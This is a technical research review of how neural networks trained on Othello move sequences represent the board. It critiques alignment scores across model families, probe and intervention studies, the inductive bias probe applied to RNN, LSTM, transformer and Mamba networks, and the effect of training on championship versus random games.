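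The unsupervised score is higher than the supervised one in five of the 14 comparable cases, including BART and Mistral on synthetic games (97.2% against 79.1%). This would be surprising if both scores were averages over the same known pairs, because the supervised map is learned from the correct pairs. The scoring method probably explains the difference. In the algorithms as Yuan and Søgaard print them, the "best aligned pairs" from step 3 replace the original pairs before the similarity is computed. They used Facebook Research's *MUSE* library, whose default measure in the unsupervised version is also an average over pairs that the method itself matched. Such a score measures how close the best matches are, so it can be high even when the best match is a different position.

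### Which networks were aligned

Yuan and Søgaard did the alignment with networks that had no pretraining and had seen 20,000 games, not with the ones that had learned to play almost perfectly. With 20,000 synthetic games, the seven models had top-1 errors of 24 to 38%.

The position from the worked game illustrates how weak that is. After f5, f6, e6, f4, there are 16 empty squares next to a disc, and nine of them are legal moves for Black. Someone who knew nothing about captures and picked one of the 16 at random would make an illegal move 44% of the time. A network that makes an illegal prediction in a quarter to a third of positions may have learned something about captures, but it can hardly both represent the board accurately and use that representation well.

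The similarity scores also don't seem to depend on how well the networks play. For the six models in the alignment table (all but Flan-T5), the average error was about twice as high on synthetic games as on championship games, but the average supervised similarity was about 82% on both. If the score mainly reflected a shared board, networks that have learned the rules better should presumably score higher. The comparison isn't clean, because the two kinds of games differ in other ways too.

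### What else could make two networks look alike

Alignment can pick up spurious correlations just as a probe can, although Yuan and Søgaard chose it partly to avoid that problem. Two networks that stored only the move number and the square just played could align perfectly after a rotation, even if neither tracked any discs. A real network stores both facts, and they are enough to predict part of the board, as Garg's probe floors show.

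A high cosine needn't even depend on such facts. Suppose each network's activation vectors all contain a fixed part that doesn't vary with the position and makes up 80% of each vector's squared length. A rotation can align the two networks' fixed parts. Cosines between mapped vectors and vectors from the other network will then average about 0.8, even when the vectors come from unrelated positions.

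Language models can have a fixed part this large. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), the average cosine between two random words is almost 1 in GPT-2's last layer and about 0.6 in most earlier layers. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) reports cosines above 0.90 for the small and medium versions of GPT-2, but finds no such clustering in the two largest. Both papers studied models trained on text, and the effect may be smaller after training on Othello. Subtracting each network's average vector before the alignment would remove the problem. *MUSE* has an option for this, which is off by default, and Yuan and Søgaard don't mention using it.

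The choice of the last layer adds a difficulty of its own, because activations there can match simply because the predictions do. A network scores each move y by multiplying its final activation vector f(x) by a fixed vector g(y). The difference between the log probabilities of y and some reference move y₀ is therefore

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x)$$

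Now take another network, with its own f′ and g′, that gives every move the same probability after every game. The right-hand side must then be the same for both. Writing the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and doing the same for the other network, gives

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \quad \text{so} \quad f(x) = L^{-\top} L'^\top f'(x)$$

if L can be inverted. One linear map then connects the final activations of the two networks in every position, whatever their earlier layers do. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains a proof of this theorem.

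With Othello's vocabulary, the theorem applies only to part of the activations. Sixty moves give 59 differences, so L can't be inverted in a network with 768 coordinates, and equal predictions determine only the part of f(x) that affects the move scores. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) mentions extending the theorem to part of the space in this way. The map also needn't be a rotation, so equal predictions don't guarantee a high Procrustes score. The networks that Yuan and Søgaard aligned surely didn't make exactly equal predictions, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) takes up the separate problem of what follows when predictions are only close.

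Similarity in the last layer is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same board representation. If both had learned to favour empty squares next to discs, they would make similar predictions, so their last layers might well look alike even if neither network represented which player owns each disc. The middle layers, where edits to the board representation have worked best, would make a better comparison.

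Yuan and Søgaard compared all the layers of GPT-2 and a smaller version of Flan-T5 with the same number of decoder layers. They trained both on 20,000 synthetic games. Corresponding layers tended to be similar, especially the last ones, which is some evidence that the networks process a game in a similar order. But the colour scale of their plot starts at 0.5, which suggests that even the least similar layers have a cosine similarity of around 0.5. Much of the higher scores may therefore come from what all the layers have in common.

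### The layout of the board and its state

Yuan and Søgaard's hypothesis concerns both the board's layout (which squares are neighbours) and its state. Their most direct evidence is about layout, which a network can learn without learning what is on each square. For a few moves in a game, they took the network's most probable next square and looked for the squares with the most similar embeddings (the vectors that represent squares inside the network). In their examples from T5 and Mistral, the square with the most similar embedding was next to the predicted square on the board.

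However, neighbouring squares tend to become playable at similar stages of a game, so their embeddings could become similar even if the model kept no record of the discs. A handful of examples also can't show how often the pattern holds. Lee and colleagues' whole-board measurements of the standard model are better evidence of learned geometry.

The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* repeats the stronger reading, that the models reconstruct the board from raw moves. It also describes Yuan and Søgaard's study as published at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, as does the paper's header. But the conference's website lists the study as a poster at a workshop on world models.

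### Adding a baseline

The alignment scores would be easier to interpret with a baseline from two networks that share nothing relevant. Yuan and Søgaard report no score for untrained networks or for randomly matched positions. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that a similarity score can't be interpreted without such a baseline, because chance gives a positive score that grows with the width of the networks and shrinks with the number of samples. Choosing the best of many pairs of layers raises this chance score further.

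Their remedy is a permutation test. A researcher shuffles the list of vectors from one network, so that each is paired with the wrong input, and computes the similarity again. After K shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K + 1}$$

For instance, if the real score is higher than all 999 shuffled scores, the p-value is 0.001. When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to earlier evidence that vision and language models converge on the same representations, most of the similarity in overall shape disappeared, but the similarity in which inputs are close neighbours remained.

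An ordinary shuffle wouldn't be enough for Othello. It would pair move 10 of one game with move 50 of another, so two networks that had stored only the move number would pass the test. A better test would shuffle only positions with the same move number and the same last move. To show that the networks share something about captures, it would also have to control for who has played where, for example by first removing from the activations everything that these facts can predict.

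### Exchanging boards between games

*MetaOthello* cites Yuan and Søgaard as evidence that the Othello finding replicates "across architectures and training setups". Their study supports this for legal play in transformers, but not for an internal board representation that the network uses. *MetaOthello*'s own experiments test more rigorously whether two representations are the same, but they compare two games inside one network rather than two networks.

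Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained a network of the standard model's size on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which captured discs disappear from the board. They trained separate linear probes for the two games. The probes' directions had an average cosine of about 0.67, which rose above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation to align them. After a rotation, even randomly shuffled directions reached 0.68. That baseline doesn't apply to Yuan and Søgaard's scores, because a rotation that has to fit only 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space has much more freedom than one that has to fit tens of thousands of activations.

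They then edited the network's board representation in one game using directions from the other game's probe. These edits changed the network's predictions nearly as effectively as edits using the matching probe. This is better evidence of a shared board than any cosine similarity, because it shows that directions from one game affect predictions in the other.

In another experiment, both games had the same rules, but one used a scrambled vocabulary in which the tokens stood for different squares. The probe directions for the two games were no more alike than random ones, with a cosine of 0.03, but after a rotation the cosine was 0.98. The researchers also fitted a single rotation to the network's activations in all layers. When they gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through the network, it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost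 perfectly. This worked wherever they applied the rotation, except after the last layer.

No published study appears to have tried the same exchange between Othello networks from different families. A researcher could run GPT-2 on a game, map its middle-layer activations into BART, and count how many of BART's predictions are legal in that game. Both networks should be trained on the full training set, which makes them play well, and the map should be fitted on other games. Success would show that the two networks represent the board similarly enough for one to use the other's representation.

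## Do recurrent and state-space models learn Othello differently?

Recurrent and state-space networks can learn to play legal Othello moves almost as reliably as transformers. In principle, a recurrent network could work out the board more simply, by storing it and updating it after each move. It is unknown whether any network has learned to do this. The main evidence comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five architectures on Othello and tested how they adapt to new tasks. They didn't probe for or edit a board representation inside any of the networks, and their results show no clear advantage for recurrence.

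### A chain of dependent flips

A flipped disc always takes the colour of the player who just moved, so a network can compute a disc's colour from who last placed or flipped it, without counting flips. The hard part is determining whether a given move flipped the disc, because that depends on the colours on the board at the time.

The worked game shows how such dependencies build up if Black and White continue with c3 and c4.

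| Move | Flips | What the capture depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Black f5 | e5 to black | The starting position |
| 2. White f6 | e5 to white | e5 is black because of move 1 |
| 3. Black e6 | e5 to black | e5 is white because of move 2 |
| 4. White f4 | e4 and f5 to white | Nothing that happened on e5 |
| 5. Black c3 | d4 to black | e5 is black because of move 3 |
| 6. White c4 | d4 to white | d4 is black because of move 5, and e4 is white because of move 4 |

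Moves 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 form a chain in which each capture required the previous one. A person with a board can ignore the chain and make one update per move, but the standard model can't, because no layer can read a finished board from an earlier move in time to use it. If each layer resolved one link, this chain would take five of the model's eight layers, and a chain of nine moves would be too long.

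However, a network can skip many of the links because every move in the list is legal and so must have captured something. When Black plays e6, the only disc it could have captured is e5, since every other neighbouring disc has an empty square behind it. So e5 must be black after the move, whatever colour it was before. The same reasoning works for moves 1, 2 and 5, and it requires knowing only which squares are occupied.

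It doesn't work for c4 because that move could have captured d4 along the row or d5 along the diagonal, and only the discs' colours show which. In the standard model, the output of neuron L1N421 is only a guess in situations like this, so it is sometimes wrong. A shallow network may therefore need to follow a real chain only where a move has several possible capture rays. No one seems to have measured how long those chains get in ordinary games.

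### What a network can carry forward

A plain recurrent network (RNN) computes its hidden state h from the previous state and the current move x:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Because this makes the update nonlinear, the effect of a move can depend on what the state already contains, as the capture rule requires. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds gates that control which parts of the state to keep and which to overwrite.

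Mamba, a state-space model, uses a linear update instead:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Mamba computes A and B from the current input, which lets it selectively keep or forget information, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Two consecutive linear updates combine into one linear update, so a computer can group the updates in any way and process all the moves of a game in parallel during training. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that this property, called associativity, makes Mamba and the similar RWKV faster to train than older recurrent networks.

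The drawback is that the update can't depend on the state. White's f6 should turn e5 white only if e5 is black and d4 is white, and a linear update can't test for that combination. Lower layers, separated from this one by nonlinear steps, have to detect that f6 flipped e5. This layer can then erase the old colour and write White's. A deep Mamba can therefore apply the capture rule, but it may need another layer for each capture that depends on an earlier one, much like a transformer.

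Even a nonlinear update doesn't fully solve the problem. In a stack of recurrent layers, information moves forward in time within each layer and up to the next one, but never down. If the third layer works out the board, the first layer can't use it at the next move. To keep an exact running board, a single layer would have to make the whole update. A plain RNN layer has only one round of weighted sums and tanh to check the capture rays, combine the results and flip the discs. That's a lot to do in one step, so a trained RNN might also rely on approximations.

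### What the theorems say about Othello

Researchers have studied mathematically which architectures can do "state tracking", which means following a system through a long series of updates. Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states using far fewer layers than updates. It combines neighbouring updates into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. A sixty-move Othello game would take about six rounds of combining.

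This method doesn't suit Othello well, though. To combine two moves without knowing the board, the network needs to represent what the pair would do to every possible board, so the construction gets wider as the number of states grows. Othello has up to 7 × 10²⁹ boards, since 60 squares can be empty, black or white and the other four can only be black or white. The theorem doesn't establish whether a network of practical size has an exact shortcut for captures.

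Other results concern the limits of models with a fixed number of layers. A standard example is the task of following a long series of rearrangements of five objects and giving the final order. *M²RNN* (2026), which proposes a new nonlinear recurrent network, argues that neither transformers nor state-space models whose transition matrix A is diagonal or independent of the input can do this. Both are limited to problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The argument about state-space models goes back to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that this argument depends on standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

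The limit doesn't apply to every network with a linear update. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, newer designs such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can track these rearrangements because their transition matrices can mix the numbers in the state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote rearrangements as computer code that occasionally prints a variable. Linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking did very well on this task, while transformers failed. But linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones when some of the actions were hidden. Othello is a little like this because the move list omits flips and passes, although the moves determine both.

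These results don't show which architecture should be better at Othello, because they concern sequences of unlimited length. An Othello game ends after at most 60 moves, and a large enough network of fixed depth can in principle handle any task of limited length. *M²RNN* lists tracking chess moves among the hard tasks, but chess pieces can change places repeatedly, while Othello discs never move. The standard model already plays almost without errors with only eight layers.

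Recurrent networks are also generally weak at recalling details from long inputs, because their state has a fixed size. This limitation should hardly matter for Othello. A board contains at most about 100 bits of information, and a network that represents the current board doesn't need the list of moves that led to it.

### Legal play in five architectures

Vafa and colleagues trained an RNN, an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 on 20 million games to predict the next move. All five had a width of 768. The table gives each network's depth, the estimated number of parameters in its layers, and the share of positions in which its most probable move was legal. The parameter estimates are based on the usual design of each kind of layer.

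| Network | Layers | Parameters, estimated | Legal top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 6 | 7 million | 99.2% |
| LSTM | 6 | 28 million | 99.6% |
| Transformer | 12 | 85 million | 99.9% |
| Mamba | 24 | 90 million | 99.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 24 | 90 million | 99.9% |

The study's main text gives the legal-move rate as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, but the exact figures in an appendix are all above 99%. So the claim that Othello-trained networks play legally extends beyond transformers.

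The figures don't support a ranking of architectures. The RNN made the most errors, about one illegal prediction every two games, but it had less than a tenth of the transformer's parameters. The figures are all top-1 scores, a lenient measure. The transformer was also apparently less accurate than the standard model, whose 99.99% would have been rounded to 100.0% in the table. Differences in training may matter as much as the type of network.

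### Teaching the networks random facts about boards

Vafa's group wanted to know what a network has learned beyond the task it was trained on. They draw an analogy with physics, where Kepler could predict the paths of planets, but Newton's laws also explained forces and applied to new problems. The group trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

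Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. (It isn't a probe in the sense used elsewhere in this report, since it doesn't read anything from activations.) For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Choose a board that many different ten-move openings lead to. The chosen board had 210 such openings, which give 2,100 inputs when every shorter beginning counts as well.
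2. Give each distinct board a random label, 0 or 1. Two move sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
3. Pick 100 inputs and fine-tune the network to predict their labels. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that has already learned another task.
4. Record the network's predictions on other inputs, then start again from the original network with new labels, 100 times in all.

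Two scores summarise the predictions. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's prediction for the sequence x, and φ(x) the board that x leads to. Before rescaling, the scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the network respects the state by giving the same answer when two move sequences lead to the same board. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states by giving answers that vary across boards. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

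Judging a network requires both scores. A network that always outputs 0 scores 1 for respecting the state and 0 for distinguishing it, while one that makes a new guess for every input scores 0 for respecting the state and 1 for distinguishing it. On this scale, the two scores add up to 1 for any network whose predictions ignore the board, so only the amount above 1 is evidence that the board influences the predictions. The last column of the next table shows this excess. Each cell gives the result first for an untrained network, which started fine-tuning from random weights, and then for a pretrained one, which had already learned to predict moves.

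| Network | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 / 0.632 | 0.990 / 0.797 | 0.22 / 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.438 / 0.563 | 0.681 / 0.610 | 0.12 / 0.17 |
| Transformer | 0.708 / 0.703 | 0.843 / 0.624 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Mamba | 0.303 / 0.682 | 0.929 / 0.728 | 0.23 / 0.41 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 / 0.653 | 0.896 / 0.694 | 0.36 / 0.35 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the pretrained networks uses the board as its basis for learning new tasks, even though all play legally. This fits the results, since none comes close to a perfect 1 on both scores. The LSTM did worst. The other four differ by at most 0.10 in the last column, too little to rank them firmly when each score has an uncertainty of about 0.02 to 0.03.

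The group also tested a simpler task, tracking a position on a line of five places as it moves left or right. The transformer did worst on this task, as the theory might suggest, and the LSTM did best, but the LSTM did worst on Othello. With 500 labelled Othello examples instead of 100, the two Mamba models did best. Their sums exceeded 1 by about 0.52 and 0.53, compared with 0.43 for the transformer. The ranking of the architectures evidently depends on the task and the amount of fine-tuning.

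### An untrained transformer scores best

The untrained networks distinguish boards better than the pretrained ones in all five architectures. This is easy to explain for the RNN, because its predictions were close to random guessing. The untrained transformer is more surprising, because it respects the state as well as the pretrained version does, distinguishes boards much better, and has the highest sum in the table.

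A transformer with random weights hasn't learned how captures work, so a network can score high on this test without having learned it. Recording which squares each player has used may be enough. At the start of training, a transformer's attention heads average fairly evenly over earlier moves, so it is less sensitive to their order than a recurrent network. The openings f5, f6, e6 and e6, f6, f5 lead to the same board, and a network that records only who played where would give the same answer for both.

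Vafa's group anticipated this problem and used openings that all end on the same board, so that a network couldn't tell boards apart by checking whether two sequences contain the same moves. But this seems to work only for the complete openings, because the shorter beginnings, which make up nine tenths of the inputs, contain different sets of squares. Comparing the scores with those of a network given only the placement of discs would show how much of each score comes from captures, but the study doesn't include that baseline. Its openings are also only ten moves long, which is too short to test how the networks handle the long chains of flips where recurrence should help most.

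### Learning useful facts about the board

The same networks also learned three tasks that depend more naturally on the board: determining which player has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. The table shows accuracy without pretraining, then with it.

| Network | More discs | Top or bottom half | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
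| RNN | 75.5 / 79.2% | 80.6 / 85.6% | 81.6 / 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6 / 90.1% | 86.4 / 92.7% | 95.3 / 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4 / 95.6% | 85.5 / 96.5% | 96.7 / 99.6% |
| Mamba | 81.6 / 93.7% | 88.8 / 93.1% | 95.2 / 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 / 97.0% | 89.1 / 97.6% | 96.9 / 99.5% |

Pretraining helped every architecture on every task. This is some of the best available evidence that recurrent and state-space networks learn something about the board when they learn to predict moves. It is weaker evidence than a good result from an ordinary probe, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and the network may have learned part of the answer during fine-tuning.

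Vafa and colleagues use these tasks to argue that networks with better inductive bias scores learn new tasks better. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report the size of its correlation with accuracy on each task, but not the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published tables gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks. The sizes match the published figures, but the negative signs mean that networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate.

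Much of this comes from the untrained RNN, which did poorly on all three tasks and has a ratio of about 23 because its D-IB of 0.990 makes the denominator tiny. Without that network, the correlation for edges shrinks to about −0.4. The sum of the two scores, which can't become extreme in this way, has correlations of roughly 0, 0.1 and 0.3 with accuracy. Either way, the data don't show that the inductive bias probe predicts which networks will learn useful facts about the board.

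### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by board, Vafa's group suggest they may generalise by something simpler, the set of legal next moves. To test this, they split pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones, and calculated D-IB for each kind of pair. All five networks distinguished boards less well when the legal moves were the same. Mamba scored 0.485 when the moves were the same and 0.729 when they differed, and the transformer scored 0.458 and 0.625. The gap was smallest for the LSTM (0.519 and 0.610) and largest for the RNN (0.521 and 0.798).

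The result fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that ordinary probes were more accurate on discs that affect the next legal moves. But boards with the same legal moves probably also tend to have more squares in common, so even a network with a perfect record of all 64 squares might treat them alike. The comparison would be more convincing if the pairs in both groups differed on the same number of squares.

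In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models to output the whole board. The models had trouble getting every square right, but the legal moves on their predicted boards often matched those on the true boards. The group describes the models as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

This is more striking at some stages of the game than at others. In the worked position after f5, f6, e6, f4, changing the colour of any one of the eight discs makes at least one of Black's nine moves illegal, so a network that got the legal moves right there could hardly be wrong about a disc. When h8 is the last empty square, 42 discs can have the wrong colour without changing which moves are legal. To show that the models represent the discs that affect legal moves more accurately than the others, the test would need a comparison with boards from the same stage that contain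 the same number of random errors.

A recurrent network's state must also hold more than the current legal moves. Two boards may allow the same moves now but different ones two turns later. A transformer could work out the difference later from the move list, but in an RNN or LSTM, earlier moves can affect later predictions only through the hidden state. If that state had merged the two boards, the network would make illegal predictions in one of the games. Since the RNN and LSTM play legally more than 99% of the time, their states must preserve most of the distinctions that affect future legality. The same applies to Mamba, except that each layer also has a short window over its last few inputs. The grouping that Vafa's team found therefore can't mean that these networks have lost everything else about the board.

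For the same reason, a recurrent network has to learn to store information before that information is useful. A transformer learns to do this partly from the training signal that flows back from later moves. When Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal in an Othello transformer, training became much less stable, the model played worse, and probes recovered far less of the board. Without this signal, nothing would train an RNN to carry information forward.

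### Does adapting to new labels show how a network predicts moves?

One objection to the inductive bias probe is that random labels are irrelevant to how a network plays Othello. Fine-tuning creates a new network, and how it handles an arbitrary task needn't reveal how the original found legal moves. Unlike the probe, edits to the stored board, such as those by Nanda and colleagues, give direct evidence about play.

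Vafa's group reply, in effect, that they are asking a different question, which is what a large pretrained model learns easily. This matters because people use such models as a starting point for new tasks. They also see two problems with ordinary probes. A probe may find several kinds of information in the activations without showing which one the network uses, and its success can depend on the choice of labels, as it did with black-and-white and player-relative discs. The inductive bias probe avoids that choice because it only tests whether two boards are the same.

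These are good reasons to study adaptation, but they don't make the results evidence against the network using an internal board to make predictions. The group's criticism of probes also applies less to interventions, which do test whether the network uses the information.

Random labels make the test especially demanding. Suppose a network represents the board perfectly, with one direction for the content of each square. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it would probably give similar predictions for boards that differ on only one or two squares, because their activations are similar. That would lower its D-IB. The test treats every board as independent of every other, but the standard model doesn't represent them that way.

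A model that represents the board perfectly could also have a low R-IB. The standard model keeps information besides the board, such as which discs the last move flipped. Two move sequences that reach the same board can differ in which discs were flipped last, and the model may learn to use that difference during fine-tuning. A low R-IB therefore shows that something besides the board influences the new predictions, but it doesn't show that the model fails to represent the board.

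Vafa and colleagues see the 2024 bag-of-heuristics report as support for their view that the Othello models rely on heuristics. The two findings are compatible, but the report concerns how a network computes the board, while their own finding concerns how well it adapts to random labels. A network could compute the exact board with a clean algorithm and still adapt badly, or build its board from rough guesses and adapt well.

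### Looking inside a recurrent Othello network

No known study probes or edits the board representation in a recurrent or state-space model trained on Othello, or looks for rule-like units in one. The programmer alxndrTL has released code for training either a Mamba or a transformer on the game. Singh and colleagues' search for rule-based neurons and Cao and colleagues' recent study of rule violations both used the standard transformer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it remains unclear how recurrent models in general store and update information in their state, and how to trace causes from one update to the next.

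Interpretability tools developed for transformers also seem to work on recurrent and state-space models. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* reproduces several transformer findings in Mamba and RWKV language models, including that simple probes can read a correct answer from a model that has learned to output a wrong one.

The closest work on a board game is HaileyStormC's amateur chess project, *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*. HaileyStormC trained a Mamba model and a transformer, each with 50 million parameters, on the same human games. Mamba had a slightly higher win rate against a weak chess engine (74.9%, compared with 71.2% for the transformer), and the two win rates fell by about the same amount when games began with 20 random moves. Linear probes could read from Mamba which side had more material and how good its position was. HaileyStormC takes this as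 evidence that the model tracks the pieces. But a model could track the material balance by counting captures, without knowing where any piece stands.

Researchers should probe the hidden state with both black-and-white and player-relative labels. Player-relative labels suit the standard transformer, but each move changes them for every disc already on the board that it doesn't flip. Mamba's update multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink the number but can't reverse its sign. It might therefore be easier for Mamba to store fixed colours and combine them with the player to move later. If so, a linear probe with black-and-white labels could succeed on Mamba's state even though it fails on a transformer.

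An intervention could reveal more in a recurrent network than in a transformer. A transformer partly undoes an edit by attending to the unedited earlier moves. As *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out, the transformer also builds its board representation gradually over several layers and uses it in several of them. A recurrent network may spread its board representation over several layers too, but it cannot look back at earlier moves, so if a researcher changes e5 from black to white in its state, the change should persist. If the network updates a board, its predictions should stay consistent with the altered game for many moves, including any later captures that involve e5.

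A recurrent network has less need for heuristics because it can have a nearly finished board available when the next move arrives. But recurrence alone wouldn't produce a capture rule shared across squares. An RNN applies the same weights at every move, not at every square, so it would still need a separate copy of the rule for each place on the board, as the standard model's neurons do. If an RNN did work more exactly than the standard model, it would probably use square-specific rules for ownership instead of heuristics.

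## Does it matter whether the training games are random or played by experts?

The kind of training games seems to matter, but the number of games may matter just as much. The network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games predicts far more illegal moves than the standard model, and its internal representation of the board is harder to read. However, it was trained on less than 1% as many games, and no published Othello experiment has fully separated the effects of game type and number. The best evidence that human games aren't an obstacle in themselves comes from chess, where a network trained on millions of them plays legally and has an internal representation of the board that a researcher can read and edit.

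### Two sets of games

Li and colleagues collected 7,605 championship games from one online archive and 132,921 from another, and used 80% of them, about 112,000 games, for training. The synthetic training set has 20 million games, nearly 180 times as many. Championship and synthetic games are about the same length, averaging 59.8 and 60.0 moves respectively, according to Yuan and Søgaard.

The two sets also cover the game very differently. There are about 24.6 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, not many more than the number of synthetic games. The championship games could cover at most one in 220 of these openings. In practice they cover far fewer, because many games start with the same openings that strong players have studied.

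Random and expert games also differ in how clearly they show which moves are legal. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards the frequencies in the games. In random games that begin f5, f6, e6, f4, each of Black's nine legal replies turns up about a ninth of the time, and the illegal c4 never does. If experts nearly always chose one of two replies, the other seven would be almost as rare as c4, and a network could predict expert moves very well without learning that those seven are legal and c4 isn't. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where ordinary training on good games doesn't separate illegal moves from bad ones.

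Expert games could also have an advantage. A strong player's choice of move depends on much more of the board than a move's legality does, so training a network to predict that choice might reward it for tracking discs that don't affect legality. It isn't obvious in advance which kind of game should produce a better representation of the board.

### Legal play and a readable board

Li and colleagues used the same design for both networks. The table gives the lowest probe error at any layer, with black, white and empty as the labels.

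| Measure | Untrained | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Linear probe error | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe error | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The championship network makes about three illegal predictions per game, while the standard model makes one in about 170 games. A nonlinear probe gets about six of the 64 squares wrong on the championship network and about one on the standard model.

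Most of the gap in probe error develops after the first layer, where the nonlinear probe's error is 12.8% for the championship network and 11.3% for the standard model. The championship network's error falls only to 9.4%, at the fourth layer, and then rises slightly, while the standard model's error keeps falling until the seventh. If the early layers compute a rough estimate of who owns each disc and later layers correct it, the championship network seems to have learned the estimate but only some of the corrections.

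The 9.4% error for the championship network is still less than half the roughly 20% that Garg got from a classifier that used only who had played where, so the network probably computes some captures. However, Garg measured the 20% on random games, and it could be different for expert games.

Missing openings alone can't explain the championship network's errors, since the network trained without one of Black's four first moves had a top-1 error of only 0.02%. But that network learned from random games, which contained captures of every kind all over the board. Expert games leave out much more than one opening, including most of the positions that follow a bad move.

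### Which squares affect a prediction

There is also some evidence that the championship network uses its internal representation of the board. When Li and colleagues edited single squares in the standard model's representation, almost the only edits that affected the probability of the predicted move were to squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, those squares usually affected the probability too, but so did many others. They attribute this to expert moves depending on complex features of the whole board.

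For example, suppose the network gives c3 a probability of 60%, and an edit to a distant disc makes f3 a better move. The probability of c3 might fall to 40% even though c3 is still legal, and the map would show the distant disc as important. In a network trained on random games, the same edit should have little effect, because good and bad legal moves are equally likely.

Errors in the method could produce a similar pattern. The edits rely on a nonlinear probe, which is less accurate on the championship network, so an edit aimed at one square may also disturb others. The maps also show only a few positions. They make it plausible that the board influences the predictions, but Li and colleagues don't give a separate score for edits to the championship network on their 2,000-position benchmark.

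### Openings that lead to the same board

A network that tracks the board should make the same predictions after f5, f6, e6 as after e6, f6, f5, because both lead to the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* builds a set of tests on this idea, using the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. The theorem implies that two histories can share a state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

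The continuations sometimes have to be long to reveal a difference. The study's example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If there are six rows, a board with three discs in the first column and a board with two there, both otherwise empty, have the same legal next moves because every column is open. Any continuation of up to three moves is also legal on both, but four more discs in the first column fit only on the second board. With 1,000 rows instead of six, a network that chose columns without any information about the board would move legally more than 99% of the time.

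The shortest continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other form the boundary between them. The researchers compare this true boundary with the network's own. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. This leads to three scores:

- **Compression precision** uses two openings that lead to the same board. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the network after the first opening and check whether it also accepts them after the second. A single disagreement gives a score of 0 for that pair.
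- **Distinction recall** uses openings that lead to different boards. It is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first opening and rejects after the second.
- **Distinction precision** works in the other direction. It is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal after the first opening and illegal after the second.

They applied the tests to the two networks that Li's group had released.

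| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The standard model's scores are excellent, and they add to the evidence from probes because the tests don't use activations. The network trained on championship games scores zero on compression, as does an untrained network.

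### Why a strong player could fail these tests

The 1% threshold works well for the standard model because it falls in the wide gap that Nanda found between the probabilities of legal and illegal moves. A network trained on expert games has no such gap. It may give a legal move that experts avoid a probability of 0.1%, and the test then counts that move as rejected. So even a network that tracked the board and predicted expert play perfectly would have a low distinction recall.

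Compression is an even stricter test. The test boards come from 1,000 random games, and two random games rarely reach the same board except near the start, so a sampled continuation is about 50 moves long, and 30 of them contain about 1,500 moves. If the network had an independent 99.8% chance of making the same decision after both openings about whether to accept each move, the pair would pass only about 5% of the time. A moderately unpopular move can easily have a probability slightly above 1% after one opening and slightly below 1% after the other.

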